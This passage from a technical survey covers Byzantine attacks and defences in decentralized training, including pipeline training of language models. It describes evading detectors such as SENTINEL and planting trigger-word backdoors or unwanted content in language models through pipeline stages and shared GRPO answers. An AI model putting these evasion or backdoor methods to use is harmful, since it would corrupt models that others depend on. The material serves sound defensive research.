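which increases whatever difference already exists between the two parts. For the chain, the Fiedler vector is proportional to (−1, 0, 1), so the attack drives the two ends apart and leaves B alone. A push of (−7, 0, 7) has the same total length as (3, −8, 5), but after one honest exchange it is still (−4.67, 0, 4.67), seven times what remains of the Dissensus push.

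An attack has a strength as well as a direction. In the experiments of Gaucher and colleagues, a Byzantine node sends node $i$ the message $x_i+\zeta_i a_i$, where $x_i$ is node $i$'s own model, $a_i$ is the direction and $\zeta_i$ is the strength. A search picks $\zeta_i$ separately for every honest node in every round, to move the result of the defence as far as possible from what the honest messages alone would have given. Earlier code started from the average honest model instead of $x_i$, but on a sparse network that average may be far from every model in node $i$'s neighbourhood, which would expose the attacker.

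The attacks are adaptive because the search runs the actual defence. But the search covers only a single line through a space with one dimension per parameter, and it maximises damage from the next exchange rather than at the end of training. No search can find the true worst case for a model with thousands of parameters.

### Small pushes over many rounds

Under plain averaging, an attack with $z=1.5$ from 24% of the workers shifts the result by only $0.36\sigma$ in each round, and every message can look normal. But the shifts have a consistent direction, so 100 of them would add up to $36\sigma$ if nothing corrected them. In contrast, 100 random errors of $\sigma$ each would mostly cancel and add up to about $10\sigma$.

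In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) build an attack around this accumulation. They work out which way the server's model would have moved without an attack, then solve an optimisation problem to find the false models that push it furthest the opposite way under the server's aggregation rule. Repeating this each round raised the error rate of a neural network on MNIST under Krum from 11% to 75%. Ordinary data poisoning, such as training on wrong labels, had limited success against the same defences, so testing only with poisoned data would make them look better than they are.

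Fang, Cao and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the theoretical guarantees of the rules they attacked. Those guarantees describe how fast the error falls as workers have more data, up to an unspecified constant. Errors of $1/\sqrt n$ and $100/\sqrt n$ satisfy the same bound, though the second may make the model useless.

The main reply to this kind of attack is momentum, the running average of gradients mentioned earlier, because it shrinks the variation that attackers hide in. At each step, a node updates its average $m$ with its latest gradient $g^t$:

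$$m^{t+1}=(1-\alpha)m^t+\alpha g^t.$$

If the noise in each gradient is independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the noise in the momentum $m$ settles at $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha/(2-\alpha)}$. With $\alpha=0.1$, a common choice, this is about $0.23\sigma$. A false update that was one standard deviation from the honest mean is now more than four standard deviations away, and a robust rule can limit its effect. He et al. list momentum among the strategies that provably defend against attacks of this type when there is a server, and their own decentralized guarantee relies on it.

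Momentum averages out only the noise from random sampling. If two nodes hold different kinds of data, their gradients differ in the same way in every round, and averaging over time preserves the difference. An attacker can still hide among honest nodes whose data differ.

### One attacker against ClippedGossip

He and colleagues tested ClippedGossip on a torus, a three-by-three grid whose edges wrap round so that every node has four neighbours. The nine honest nodes held different digits from MNIST, and two attackers were linked to randomly chosen nodes. The attackers tried A Little Is Enough, Fall of Empires, wrong labels and flipped bits. ClippedGossip did better than the other rules against every attack.

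*Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?* (Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso, 2023) uses nearly the same setup with different attacks. It has eight honest nodes and one Byzantine node, gives the nodes different digits, and copies the main training settings, including momentum and a clipping radius of 1. The attacker knows every message in the network and all the link weights, but not the honest nodes' data.

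In the state-override attack, the Byzantine node chooses a target model for the whole network and sends each neighbour the message that would bring a plain average to that target, like the −12 in the four-value example. ClippedGossip limits how far this moves a neighbour in one exchange, but the node repeats the attack every round. Once its neighbours are close to the target, they pass the target on to their own neighbours. For simplicity, Raynal and colleagues chose a target model in which every parameter is zero.

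The sandtrap attack isolates one victim. The Byzantine node sends the victim a message that cancels everything the victim's honest neighbours contribute, so the victim learns only from its own data. Against a plain average, this message is the same as Dissensus with $\varepsilon=1$. The Byzantine node sends its other neighbours a combination of honest models that excludes the victim's.

The experiments test both attacks on the torus and on a dumbbell, which is two groups of nodes joined through the victim. Each experiment was repeated with the ideal radius from the theorem, which requires knowing which nodes are honest. The table shows accuracy after 300 passes through the data.

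| Network and radius | No attack | State-override | Sandtrap: victim | Sandtrap: other honest nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torus, constant radius | 87.0% | 9.8% | 9.2% | 49.4% |
| Torus, ideal radius | 83.9% | 9.8% | 15.4% | 62.1% |
| Dumbbell, constant radius | 80.8% | 9.8% | 9.0% | 35.3% |
| Dumbbell, ideal radius | 62.6% | 9.8% | 23.5% | 43.3% |

An accuracy of 9.8% on ten digits is no better than guessing. State-override brought every honest node to the all-zero model within 150 passes in all four cases.

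The sandtrap also hurt the nodes it wasn't aimed at. On the dumbbell, isolating the victim cuts the link between the groups, and the victim's own group did worst because it still received the victim's poor models. The messages to the other nodes may have added to the harm. In the formula as Raynal and colleagues write it, the weights add up to less than 1, so those nodes receive a shrunken average that pulls them towards zero.

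The ideal radius failed against state-override sooner than the constant one. It depends on the distance between a node and its honest neighbours, which the attack increases. Early in training, the radius grew to as much as 1,000 times its normal size, which let the attacker make larger changes. Raynal and colleagues suggest that an attacker could first inflate the radius and then send its harmful models.

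### Whether the result contradicts the proof

ClippedGossip's theorem requires a connected honest subgraph and a small Byzantine weight. Raynal and colleagues' setup meets the first requirement, but its Byzantine weight is large. They nevertheless write that the setup fulfils all the method's assumptions and that the method offers no protection despite its proof.

On the torus, each of the attacker's neighbours has four neighbours, so the attacker gets a weight of ¼, or ⅕ if a node counts itself. The original proof doesn't cover this case because it needs $b$ to be below $\gamma^2/32$, which is at most about 3% on any network. Gaucher and colleagues' newer analysis tolerates more, but it doesn't cover this case either. With links of weight 1, the torus without its Byzantine node has an algebraic connectivity $\mu$ of 2, and $b$ is 1. Their universal limit requires $2b<\mu$, but here the two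 are equal, so no algorithm can have a guarantee based on those two numbers.

The radius also matters, because the fall from 87.0% to 9.8% occurred with a constant radius, which the theorem doesn't cover. Gaucher and colleagues rule out a robustness guarantee for a constant radius. It was still a fair test of the method as people might use it, because He and colleagues used the same constant in most of their experiments.

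Even if $b$ had been small enough, the theorem allows an error that grows with $\zeta^2$, and splitting the digits among the nodes makes $\zeta^2$ large. The theorem also bounds the gradient, not the accuracy. In a network of this type with every parameter at zero, all the gradients vanish except those of the constants added to the final outputs, and those are close to zero when the digits are about equally common. Training would therefore almost stop at the useless model the attacker chose, even without an attack, so ending up there might not contradict the theorem.

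The experiment doesn't contradict the proof, but it shows how little the proof covers. None of the guarantees for ClippedGossip apply on this network, even against a single attacker among nine nodes.

The torus can still be defended, though. It has more than three nodes per attacker and stays connected after the loss of any two nodes, so it meets the classical conditions for tolerating one fault. Nodes could relay their models by several separate routes and compare the copies, but this would require much more communication. ClippedGossip and the other rules described earlier use only what the neighbours themselves send.

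### Whether a server always makes training more robust

Raynal and colleagues go on to claim that decentralized learning always provides less robustness than federated learning. They give four reasons.

- With bounded updates, a participant's influence on the server's model is $1/n$. In a sparse network, its influence on a neighbour is one over that neighbour's number of links, which is usually much more.
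- A Byzantine node can target some nodes and spare the rest, while a server sends everyone the same model.
- It can send different messages to different nodes.
- It sees its neighbours' individual models, whereas a participant in federated learning sees only the server's combined one.

The argument is sound for a fully connected network if the server is honest and uses the same rule as the nodes. An attacker can send every node the message it would have sent the server, so it can do at least as much damage as in federated learning. To show that it can do more, Raynal and colleagues ran an attack on nine fully connected nodes with plain averaging, and accuracy was lower than with a server. However, the decentralized attacker sent each node a noisy copy of that node's own model, while the federated attacker sent the server a noisy average of all the honest models.

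They repeated the comparison with two robust rules, the geometric median and ClippedGossip, and accuracy was extremely close with and without a server. This fits poorly with their statement that robust aggregation doesn't close the gap.

"Always" is also too strong because limits on links can protect a decentralized network from a Byzantine majority. Suppose 100 honest nodes are all linked to each other, and 150 Byzantine nodes have one link each, spread so that no honest node has more than two Byzantine neighbours. With weights of 1, $b$ is 2 and $\mu$ is 100, which is well within the guarantee for CS+. A server that accepted updates from all 250 nodes would get most of them from Byzantine nodes, and no rule could protect it. The example requires that attackers can't make more links, as can be the case when nodes have to be physically near each other or know each other.

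The comparison also assumes a trustworthy server. A Byzantine server can send any model to every participant. Raynal and colleagues make a good case for using a server when an honest one is available and every participant can reach it.

### Comparing defences under tuned attacks

Gaucher and colleagues ran a more systematic comparison in 2025. Their main network has two cliques of 13 honest nodes, with each node linked to eight in the other clique, so $\mu$ is 16. They trained on MNIST with unevenly distributed digits and increased the Byzantine weight from 1 to 11. GTS has a proven guarantee up to a weight of 1 and CS+ up to 3, and each may fail beyond its limit. No rule can have a guarantee at a weight of 8 or more.

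Gaucher and colleagues tested GTS, CS+, a practical version of ClippedGossip and the 2023 rule by Wu and colleagues. The Spectral Heterogeneity attack disrupted every method except CS+ more than the Dissensus or A Little Is Enough attacks did. CS+ was highly resilient. They conclude that the theory ranks the existing methods correctly and that some fail before the universal limit.

Up to a weight of 3, both a proof and an experiment support CS+. From 4 to 7, only the experiment does, and an attack in some other direction might succeed. The researchers invented both CS+ and the attack that worked best against the other rules, and they ran each training experiment only once. For their simpler experiments, in which nodes only average numbers, they used six random starts and reported the best, worst and mean results.

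Tests from 2026 vary other parts of the attack. Gabrielli and Tolomei, as described earlier, moved the attackers around the network. *Beyond Passive Aggregation* (Pan and Tang, 2026) studies backdoor attackers who know how the defence detects them. Such an attacker trains its model to simultaneously classify ordinary images correctly, give the wrong answer on marked ones, and get a low score from the detector. An attacker can add any fixed measure of suspicion to its loss function in this way.

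They describe the spread of a backdoor with an injection model borrowed from epidemiology:

$$s(t+1)=(I-\Lambda)\,W s(t)+u.$$

Here $s(t)$ contains the backdoor's strength at each node, $W$ is now the matrix of averaging weights, $\Lambda$ describes how quickly honest training erases the backdoor, and $u$ is what the attackers add in every round. If honest training removes 10% per round, then under the paper's bound the strength at a node two links from the attacker can build up to at most 8.1 times the amount added in one round. In the experiments, the success rate of backdoors rose gradually with this bound in transformers but jumped in image-recognition networks. A test at a few widely spaced strengths could miss such a jump.

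Pan and Tang propose a defence in which nodes probe the models they receive with secret random inputs. They report that it competes well with the best existing defences against adaptive backdoors. But its advantage depends on the attacker not knowing the probes, and an omniscient attacker would know them. The attacker in the equation also adds the same amount every round, whereas a Byzantine node could vary it. The experiments therefore support the defence against a capable but limited attacker, but don't establish whether it works in the worst case.

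### What a credible test reports

No experiment can cover every attack, but researchers can report enough for others to judge how thoroughly they searched for attacks. How much they report varies a lot from test to test.

| | Attacker's knowledge | Placement | Fitted to the defence | Strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch and colleagues | Its own workers' data | Not relevant with a server | By formula, for the trimmed mean | A few fixed values |
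| Raynal and colleagues | All messages and weights | One position in each of two networks | No, the messages target a plain average | Full cancellation only |
| Gaucher and colleagues | Everything | A set weight of attackers around honest nodes | Yes | Searched for each node and round |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | None needed for the messages | Random or at key positions | No | Fixed random noise |

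The report should first state what the attacker knows, whether it can send different messages to different neighbours, and how much weight it has at each honest node. The number of attackers alone is misleading, as Raynal's case of one attacker in nine shows.

Experimenters also need to choose carefully where to place the attackers. Bhattacharya, Helo and Siegel (2024), in *Impact of Network Topology on Byzantine Resilience in Decentralized Federated Learning*, trained 128 nodes on MNIST in a network where a few hubs have most of the links. When 30% of the nodes were Byzantine and placed at random, Krum and the geometric median kept accuracy at roughly 87%. When 25% were Byzantine and placed at the biggest hubs, accuracy fell to 5% under Krum and 15% under the geometric median. The attackers sent only random noise, so even these figures are probably far from the worst case.

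A credible test also includes attacks designed against the defence being tested, with a description of how the researchers searched for the most damaging attack strength. The search has to include weak attacks, since in the four-value example the most harmful value was much smaller than the obvious one. Publishing the damage at every strength tried would let readers see whether the worst value was at the edge of the range, in which case the search stopped too early.

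Researchers should report the worst result as well as the mean, across honest nodes and across repeated runs. On the torus, the sandtrap attack left its victim at 9.2% accuracy and the other nodes at 49.4%, but the mean was about 44%. If an attack isolated one node in a hundred and spared the rest, the mean would fall by less than a percentage point. Baruch and colleagues report the highest accuracy reached in any round, which understates the damage if the model got worse afterwards. Gaucher and colleagues plot both the loss on the training data and the accuracy on new data, because the two didn't always change together under the Dissensus and Spectral Heterogeneity attacks.

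## Large models trained across untrusted computers

A language model with billions of parameters is often too big to fit on one volunteer's computer, so networks that train such models over the internet use pipeline parallelism. They split the model's layers into consecutive stages and give each stage to a different computer. A Byzantine node in a pipeline holds only a few layers, but its messages affect how all the other layers are trained.

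### What a stage sends

In the forward pass, the first stage processes some text and sends its output, a list of numbers called activations, to the second stage. Each later stage processes the activations it receives and sends its own output to the next, until the last stage computes the loss. In the backward pass, each stage computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations it received and sends it to the previous stage. Every stage uses these gradients to update its own parameters.

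Suppose three stages multiply their input by 2, 3 and 4. If the input is 1, the first stage sends 2, the second sends 6, and the output is 24. The correct output is 20 and the loss is half the squared error, so the gradient at the output is 4. Stage 3 sends back 4 × 4 = 16, stage 2 sends back 16 × 3 = 48, and stage 1 updates its parameter with a gradient of 48.

If stage 2 is Byzantine and sends −6 instead of 6, the output becomes −24 and the gradient there becomes −44. Stage 3 then sends back −176, and stage 1 receives −528 even if stage 2 follows the protocol from then on. Stage 1's update is now eleven times as large and goes in the wrong direction, although stages 1 and 3 computed everything correctly.

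The rules for averaging models can't help stage 3, which receives a single message and has nothing to compare it with. *Position* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason why defences from federated learning don't carry over to pipelines. Many networks run several copies of the pipeline in parallel, but each copy processes different text, so even honest copies of a stage send different activations. Robust aggregation can protect the step where the copies average their parameter gradients, but by then false activations may already have distorted the gradients that honest nodes computed.

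Lu and colleagues split several language models across six machines and had one machine attack. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Without an attack, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters had a perplexity of 53 on web text. At an attack rate of 70%, this rose to 3,226 when the attacking machine reversed the signs of its activations, and to 2,065 when it replaced gradients with random noise. Results at a rate of 30% were erratic, and some attacked models did better than the clean ones, possibly because the clean ones had overfitted.

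### Comparing messages with a moving average

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, compare each message with earlier ones from the same stage. Their system, developed at the company Pluralis Research, places trusted verifier nodes between the stages and routes all messages through them. If a stage has $d$ copies and copy $r$ sends activations $h_t^{(r)}$ at step $t$, the verifier keeps the moving average

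$$m_t=\beta\,m_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,\frac{1}{d}\sum_{r=1}^{d}h_t^{(r)}.$$

With $\beta=0.9$, the latest step counts for 10% and older steps for less and less. Activation gradients have their own average, with $\beta=0.8$.

The verifier measures how far each message is from the average in four ways: the mean absolute difference, a squared distance after standardising both, the share of numbers with the opposite sign, and a comparison of the two distributions along random directions. It flags a message that fails any one of the tests. A message fails if its deviation $\Gamma$ satisfies

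$$|\Gamma-q_2|\ge k\,(q_3-q_1),$$

where $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are the quartiles of recent deviations that passed. The system starts from the conventional $k=1.5$ and adjusts it to keep false alarms rare. If the quartiles are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, for example, the verifier flags deviations of 1.8 or more. It also flags those of 0.6 or less, so a message can be suspiciously close to the average.

A deviation more than 100 times the threshold leads to an immediate ban. Smaller violations add one to a counter, and five get the node banned. Every 100 consecutive clean steps remove one violation, which spares honest nodes that occasionally send something odd. However, an attacker could also send one mildly false message every 101 steps and never be banned. When a verifier flags a message, it alerts the verifiers further along so that they don't blame honest nodes for processing bad input. In the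 backward pass, the affected nodes receive the stored average gradient instead of a real one.

The main experiments trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 nodes, arranged as 16 stages with eight copies of each. Two of the eight nodes at a stage were malicious, but only a quarter of the attackers were active at a time. Training ran for 5,000 steps, and the checks began after 1,000. The attackers sent constants, random numbers, rescaled or outdated values, values with some signs flipped, and values with added noise. They also sent "invisible noise", an adaptation of A Little Is Enough.

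The F1 score in the table combines the share of attackers that the system caught with the share of flagged nodes that were attackers. It is 100% only if both shares are 100%.

| Attack | F1 score | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.819 | 3.821 |
| Activations: all zeros | 100% | 3.809 | 11.761 |
| Activations: added noise | 88% | 3.830 | 3.892 |
| Activations: invisible noise | 100% | 3.826 | 7.682 |
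| Gradients: all zeros | 100% | 3.829 | 3.942 |
| Gradients: 100 steps old | 100% | 3.826 | 10.157 |
| Gradients: invisible noise | 88% | 3.943 | 4.176 |
| Gradients: 1% of signs flipped | 0% | 3.990 | 3.982 |

SENTINEL's F1 scores were above 90% for most of the single attacks, though Dolatabadi and colleagues describe them as consistently above 90%. It missed four of the gradient attacks entirely. When three of the eight nodes at each stage used a random mixture of attacks at the same time, the scores were between 87% and 90%, and the final loss was still within about 0.01 of a clean run's.

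SENTINEL's results were more uneven in larger runs. The largest model had 4 billion parameters and trained on 176 nodes. SENTINEL caught 69% of the attackers, for an F1 score of 80%, and the loss was 3.714, compared with 3.668 for a clean run. On a network of 256 nodes, it caught only 26% of the attackers that added noise to their activations. With a 1.2-billion-parameter model and outdated activations, it caught every attacker, but five of every eight nodes it flagged were honest. The researchers say they did little tuning for the last two runs.

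They also ran the system inside SWARM, an existing framework that sends each batch of data to whichever node is available at the next stage. The 128 nodes ran on rented cloud machines that could drop out, and in most stages 37.5% of the nodes were malicious. The attacks disrupted training only when the checks were absent.

### Whether undetected attacks are harmless

SENTINEL's misses would matter less if the missed attacks did little damage. Dolatabadi and colleagues plotted more than 75 attack set-ups and found that the most damaging ones generally had high detection scores. They also prove that training converges to the neighbourhood of a point where it would normally stop, and that the neighbourhood's size is proportional to the detection threshold. The theorem assumes a fixed threshold, but SENTINEL keeps adjusting its threshold.

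The pattern has exceptions. Without any checks, setting gradients to zero raised the loss to 3.942, and flipping 1% of their signs raised it to 3.982. SENTINEL caught all the attackers who set gradients to zero but none of those who flipped signs, even though flipping signs did more damage. It raised the final perplexity from about 46 to 54, a far smaller increase than the worst attacks caused, but one that would still matter to somebody paying for the training.

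The researchers also tested an attacker that knows how SENTINEL works. It keeps its own moving average and sends values close to that average but consistently shifted in a chosen direction. SENTINEL caught all such attackers. But the attack was not subtle, since without the checks it raised the loss to about 7.8, as high as random numbers did. A harder test would search for the most damaging message that stays just inside all four thresholds. Messages that pass also feed into the average and the thresholds, so a patient attacker might gradually shift both.

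Loss is also an incomplete measure of harm. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that leaves the loss almost unchanged. The team, led by researchers at the decentralized-computing company Gensyn, split a 1-billion-parameter language model into four stages and gave the attacker control of the second. The other nodes were training the model to discuss finance. The attacker never saw the model's input or output text, but it knew the model's original parameters and which layers it held. It prepared an altered version of its stage before training, then gradually mixed the alteration into the stage during training.

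After the attack, the model gave unsafe answers to 94% of harmful requests that contained a secret trigger word, compared with about 20% for a model trained without the attack. Additional safety training reduced the attack's success rate only to slightly more than 60%. Adding the whole alteration at the start worked less well, because the loss jumped visibly and safety training removed the alteration.

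*Backdoor in the Middle*, Gensyn's summary of the study, concludes that verification systems based on learning may provide no security against such attacks. That may be too pessimistic about SENTINEL, which examines the activations and gradients passed between stages rather than the loss, but neither team tested it against this backdoor. Still, the backdoor shows that an attack can be hard to detect and still do harm. Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the threats their system doesn't address, and their convergence theorem doesn't rule them out, since a model can be close to the best achievable loss and still contain one.

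### Assumptions that weaken the attacker

SENTINEL's attacker is much weaker than the one in the earlier theorems. The verifiers and the nodes that run the first and last stages must be honest, and so must every node during the warm-up, when the system learns what normal messages look like.

| | Attacker in the theorems on gossip | Attacker in SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted participants | None that the nodes can identify | Verifiers, first stage, last stage |
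| When it may attack | From the first round | After an honest warm-up |
| Limit on numbers | Byzantine weight at each honest node | Fewer than half of the nodes at each stage |
| Collusion | Unlimited | None in the basic model, partial in the tests |
| Averaging of updates between copies | The step it attacks | Assumed honest |

Dolatabadi and colleagues defend these assumptions as practical. A verifier does little computing, so whoever runs the network can afford to run the verifiers too. At the cloud prices they quote, a verifier costs about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a node that trains part of a 4-billion-parameter model. They also say organisers commonly start a run on their own machines and let volunteers join once it is stable. In their example, the organiser first trains a 40-layer model on 40 of its own nodes, then adds 280 public ones.

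This is reasonable if the participants already rely on an organiser to start the run and publish the model. But the organiser is then a trusted central party, much like the server in federated learning. In the 320-node example, the organiser controls only one of the eight nodes at each stage, so the other seven could still include a malicious majority.

The ban on collusion is easier to relax. Detection held up in tests until about 60% of the attackers colluded. Beyond that, SENTINEL flagged many more honest nodes. The assumption about averaging is also less restrictive than it looks, because a network can add an older aggregation rule at that step. With Krum or Bulyan added, training under mixed attacks still ended with a loss close to that of a run without attacks.

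### Repeating the work

A verifier that has the same input and parameters can repeat a computation to check whether the result is right, however unusual the result is. It does not need to guess what a normal message looks like.

Lu and colleagues build this into the pipeline. Each stage also holds a copy of the previous stage's layers. It receives both the input and the output of the previous stage, runs the input through the copied layers, and raises an alarm if the result doesn't match the output. An attacker might pass this test by inventing an input and correctly computing the matching output. To prevent that, each stage also sends its output two stages ahead, where the receiver compares it with the input forwarded by the stage in between.

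A malicious stage can raise a false alarm, so an alarm alone doesn't identify the attacker. A trusted central server, which relays all the messages, narrows the suspects to two neighbouring stages and skips both for that step. In the experiments, models trained this way under attack had lower perplexity than models trained normally with no attack. Lu and colleagues suspect that skipping layers reduced overfitting.

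They claim a detection rate of 100% based on a logical argument, and didn't measure it separately. The argument assumes that only one stage is malicious and that the first stage, the last stage and the server are honest. Two neighbouring attackers could defeat the check if the first sent a false output and the second processed it correctly without reporting it, because the next stage would find that everything matched. The check also requires two computers to produce the same numbers, but different graphics processors can round the same calculation differently. Allowing for these differences leaves some room for small false values to pass.

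Whether duplication would expose Gensyn's backdoor depends on how the copies stay up to date. A neighbour that trained its own copy of the layers should notice when the attacker's parameters no longer matched. If it instead copied the attacker's latest parameters, it would copy the backdoor too.

Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that duplicating every computation halves the speed of training, because half of the nodes only repeat the others' work. A network can avoid most of this slowdown by checking a random sample of the computations.

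*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) presents such a scheme, called BTARD. Every node holds the whole model and all the training data, so BTARD isn't a pipeline. Every node can also communicate with every other.

1. A public random number determines which data each node uses. The node computes its gradient and broadcasts a hash, a short fingerprint that commits it to that result.
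2. The nodes share the work of combining the gradients, with a clipping rule that limits the influence of any one of them.
3. They jointly draw a new random number that no node can predict or control. It selects one or more validators and a node for each to check.
4. Each validator repeats its target's computation, and accuses the target if the result doesn't match the hash.
5. After an accusation, all the nodes repeat the computation. They ban the target if it cheated and the validator if the accusation was false.

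The attacker can know everything except the honest nodes' private keys and the inner workings of the random draw. The draw must be unpredictable because an attacker that could foresee it, like the one in Chen and colleagues' analysis, would cheat only when nobody was going to check.

### How often checks catch a cheat

If each false update has a probability $q$ of being checked by an honest validator, the probability of catching a node that cheats $k$ times is

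$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

The main test of BTARD had 16 nodes, seven of them Byzantine, and one validator per step. Byzantine validators never accused anyone. If every node is equally likely to be drawn, the validator is honest with probability 9/16 and checks a particular cheater among the other 15 nodes with probability 1/15, so $q$ is 3.75%.

| Chance that an honest validator checks a false update | Caught after 1 cheat | After 10 | After 100 |
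|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 3.75% | 4% | 32% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |

A node that cheats at every step lasts 27 steps on average and has a 99.7% chance of being caught within 150. This fits what Gorbunov and colleagues observed when they trained an image-recognition network in which seven nodes began attacking at step 1,000. The other nodes had usually banned all seven within 150 steps. With one validator, training recovered from every attack they tried except A Little Is Enough, which required two validators, or an eighth of the network's computing power. Language-model training also recovered when seven of 16 machines attacked it.

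Bans allow a stronger guarantee than aggregation rules can give. Attackers can deviate only a finite number of times on average, so their effect fades, and in the long run training needs about as many steps as it would without them. The proof requires an honest majority and access to all the data for every node. Sharing the data removes the problem of honest nodes with unusual data, but it excludes hospitals that want to keep their records private.

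Random checks work less well if a few false messages can do lasting damage. If the checks have a 3.75% chance of catching an attacker at each step, the attacker has an 83% chance of getting through five steps unnoticed. In BTARD, clipping limits the damage an attacker can do in that time. Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random checks for pipelines because some attacks on pipelines can damage training within a few steps.

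Other schemes try to make checking less work by encoding the computation so that it reveals errors. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (Martínez-Luaña, Gude-Santos and colleagues, 2026) combines such encoding with tests on groups of nodes to isolate attackers without a trusted aggregator.

### When nodes exchange text

In some forms of reinforcement learning, nodes don't need to exchange parameters or activations at all. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, study networks that use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the nodes' models write a group of answers, and the nodes share them as text. An automatic check gives each answer a reward $r$, typically 1 if it is correct and in the right format and 0 if not. Every node then trains its own model on all the answers, using the score

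$$\hat A=\frac{r-\text{mean reward in the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}.$$

When an answer gets a positive score, training makes every word in it more likely, including words that didn't help make it correct. An attacker can therefore submit correct answers that also contain something unwanted. Suppose the attacker submits three of 12 answers, all correct, and only one of the nine honest answers is correct. The correct answers score 1.41 and the others −0.71. The attacker wrote a quarter of all the answers but three-quarters of the ones that training reinforces, so an honest majority gives little protection.

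The researchers tested this with four nodes, one malicious, and 1.5-billion-parameter models. An irrelevant phrase appeared in almost all the honest models' answers after about 40 training steps. In other experiments, honest models learned a false piece of arithmetic about 90% of the time, and more than half of their programs used a code library the attacker had chosen. A fourth attack made their answers more than twice as long, which would make the models more expensive to run.

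Blagoev and colleagues tried two defences. The first assumes that all nodes have the same model, and rejects an answer if that model would have been very unlikely to produce one of its words. It stopped the irrelevant phrase and the code library but not the false arithmetic, probably because the wrong number was already a plausible output for the model. The second defence uses another language model to judge each answer. It also stopped the phrase and the library. The honest nodes' models still learned the false arithmetic at first, but later unlearned it. Neither defence stopped the long answers, which were correct and came from the model itself.

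The judge accepted only about 75% of good honest answers in a separate test. A larger judge accepted 96% of them, but it also accepted 37% of the answers with the irrelevant phrase, compared with about 4% for the smaller judge. None of the attacks was designed with the defences in mind. An attacker that knew about the judge could add text to mislead it, which the paper leaves to future work.

If the nodes have identical models, publish the random numbers they used, and can reproduce each other's calculations exactly, anyone can regenerate an answer and reject the original if a single word differs. This check would catch even the attacker that picks the longest of many answers, but it isn't possible when participants train different models.

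### False identities

A ban is a weak penalty if the attacker can immediately rejoin under another name. In a Sybil attack, an attacker can also register enough names at once to become the majority. The basic version of BTARD avoids this by fixing the list of participants at the start, which means no new volunteers can join.

For open networks, Gorbunov and colleagues propose a probation period. A newcomer must prove it has computed gradients honestly over many consecutive steps before its work counts. Each extra identity then requires real computation, so an attacker's influence depends on its hardware rather than on how many identities it creates. If probation lasted 1,000 steps, an attacker in the example above would have to do 1,000 steps of honest work to cheat for an average of 27 steps.

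Gorbunov and colleagues call this a heuristic, and it assumes that the attacker has limited computing power. If volunteers contribute 90 graphics processors, an attacker with ten can maintain about a tenth of the identities, while an attacker who rents 100 can maintain a majority.

Paying participants gives them a motive to fake their work, even if they don't want to damage the model. Dolatabadi and colleagues envision networks that pay people for their contributions, and one attack they test is a node that sends a constant instead of doing the computation. In 2025, Blagoev and colleagues knew of a few test deployments of decentralized reinforcement learning but no active system that paid its participants.

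In a pipeline, an attacker doesn't need a majority of the whole network, because SENTINEL's guarantee already fails if half of the nodes at one stage are malicious. An attacker that can choose where its identities go would put them all at the same stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues therefore consider assigning nodes to stages at random. With $p$ stages, $d$ nodes at each and $b$ malicious nodes in total, they prove that every stage has fewer than $d/2$ malicious nodes with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ if

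$$b\le \frac{dp}{2}-p\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{p}{\epsilon}}.$$

For 16 stages of eight nodes and $\epsilon=0.01$, the right-hand side is negative, so the result gives no guarantee for a network the size of the one in the main experiments. If each node in the 14 middle stages of such a network had a one-in-four chance of being malicious, attackers would have an 82% chance of making up at least half of some stage. The experiments avoided this by fixing the number of attackers at each stage. Random assignment works better in large networks. With 100 nodes at each of the 16 stages, about 31% of all nodes can be malicious under the same formula.

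## Why defences are judged against the worst case, and when that is too strict

SENTINEL relies on trusted verifiers and an honest warm-up, which the theorems on gossip averaging don't assume. Such assumptions can reduce a defence's overhead, but the defence then loses some of the guarantees that the worst-case standard provides.

### What the standard offers

Researchers publish their defences, so attackers can study them. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) surveys attacks on training data and lists several designed to get past particular defences. Three of these broke Neural Cleanse, which looks for a backdoor by searching for a small pattern that reliably makes the model misclassify images. Another got past outlier detectors by placing several false examples close together, so that none looked like an outlier. If a proof covers every message an attacker could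 send, redesigning the message cannot defeat the defence.

Attackers can also adapt to the assumptions of a proof. In a fully connected network of 100 nodes, the guarantee for CS+ holds for at most 19 Byzantine nodes. An attacker who knows this limit would try to control 20. In a sparse network, the attacker would gather its nodes around a single victim.

A second reason for the standard is that one guarantee covers malice, software bugs and corrupted data. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) criticises the standard but acknowledges that a defence can't tell deliberate corruption from arbitrary system failures. The guarantee still holds only up to a certain number of simultaneous failures, and bugs often affect many nodes together. If 30 of the 100 nodes install a release that computes gradients wrongly, they exceed the limit for CS+ even though nobody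 is attacking.

Corrupted data can exceed the limit even more easily. Suppose that 2% of the labels at every hospital are wrong. If every hospital with bad data counts as Byzantine, there are no honest nodes left. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, handle this case separately, for systems with a server. They let $f$ of the $n$ workers have entirely corrupt data, and let every worker have $c$ corrupt records out of $m$. The smallest error that any method can guarantee is then of the order of

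$$\frac{f}{n}\,\zeta^2+\frac{c}{m}\,\sigma^2,$$

up to a factor that depends on the loss function. Here $\zeta^2$ measures how much the honest workers' gradients differ from each other, and $\sigma^2$ how much gradients vary between the records of one worker. A few bad records everywhere therefore do limited damage, whatever the differences between hospitals. When those differences are large, the same number of bad records does more harm if a few hospitals hold them all.

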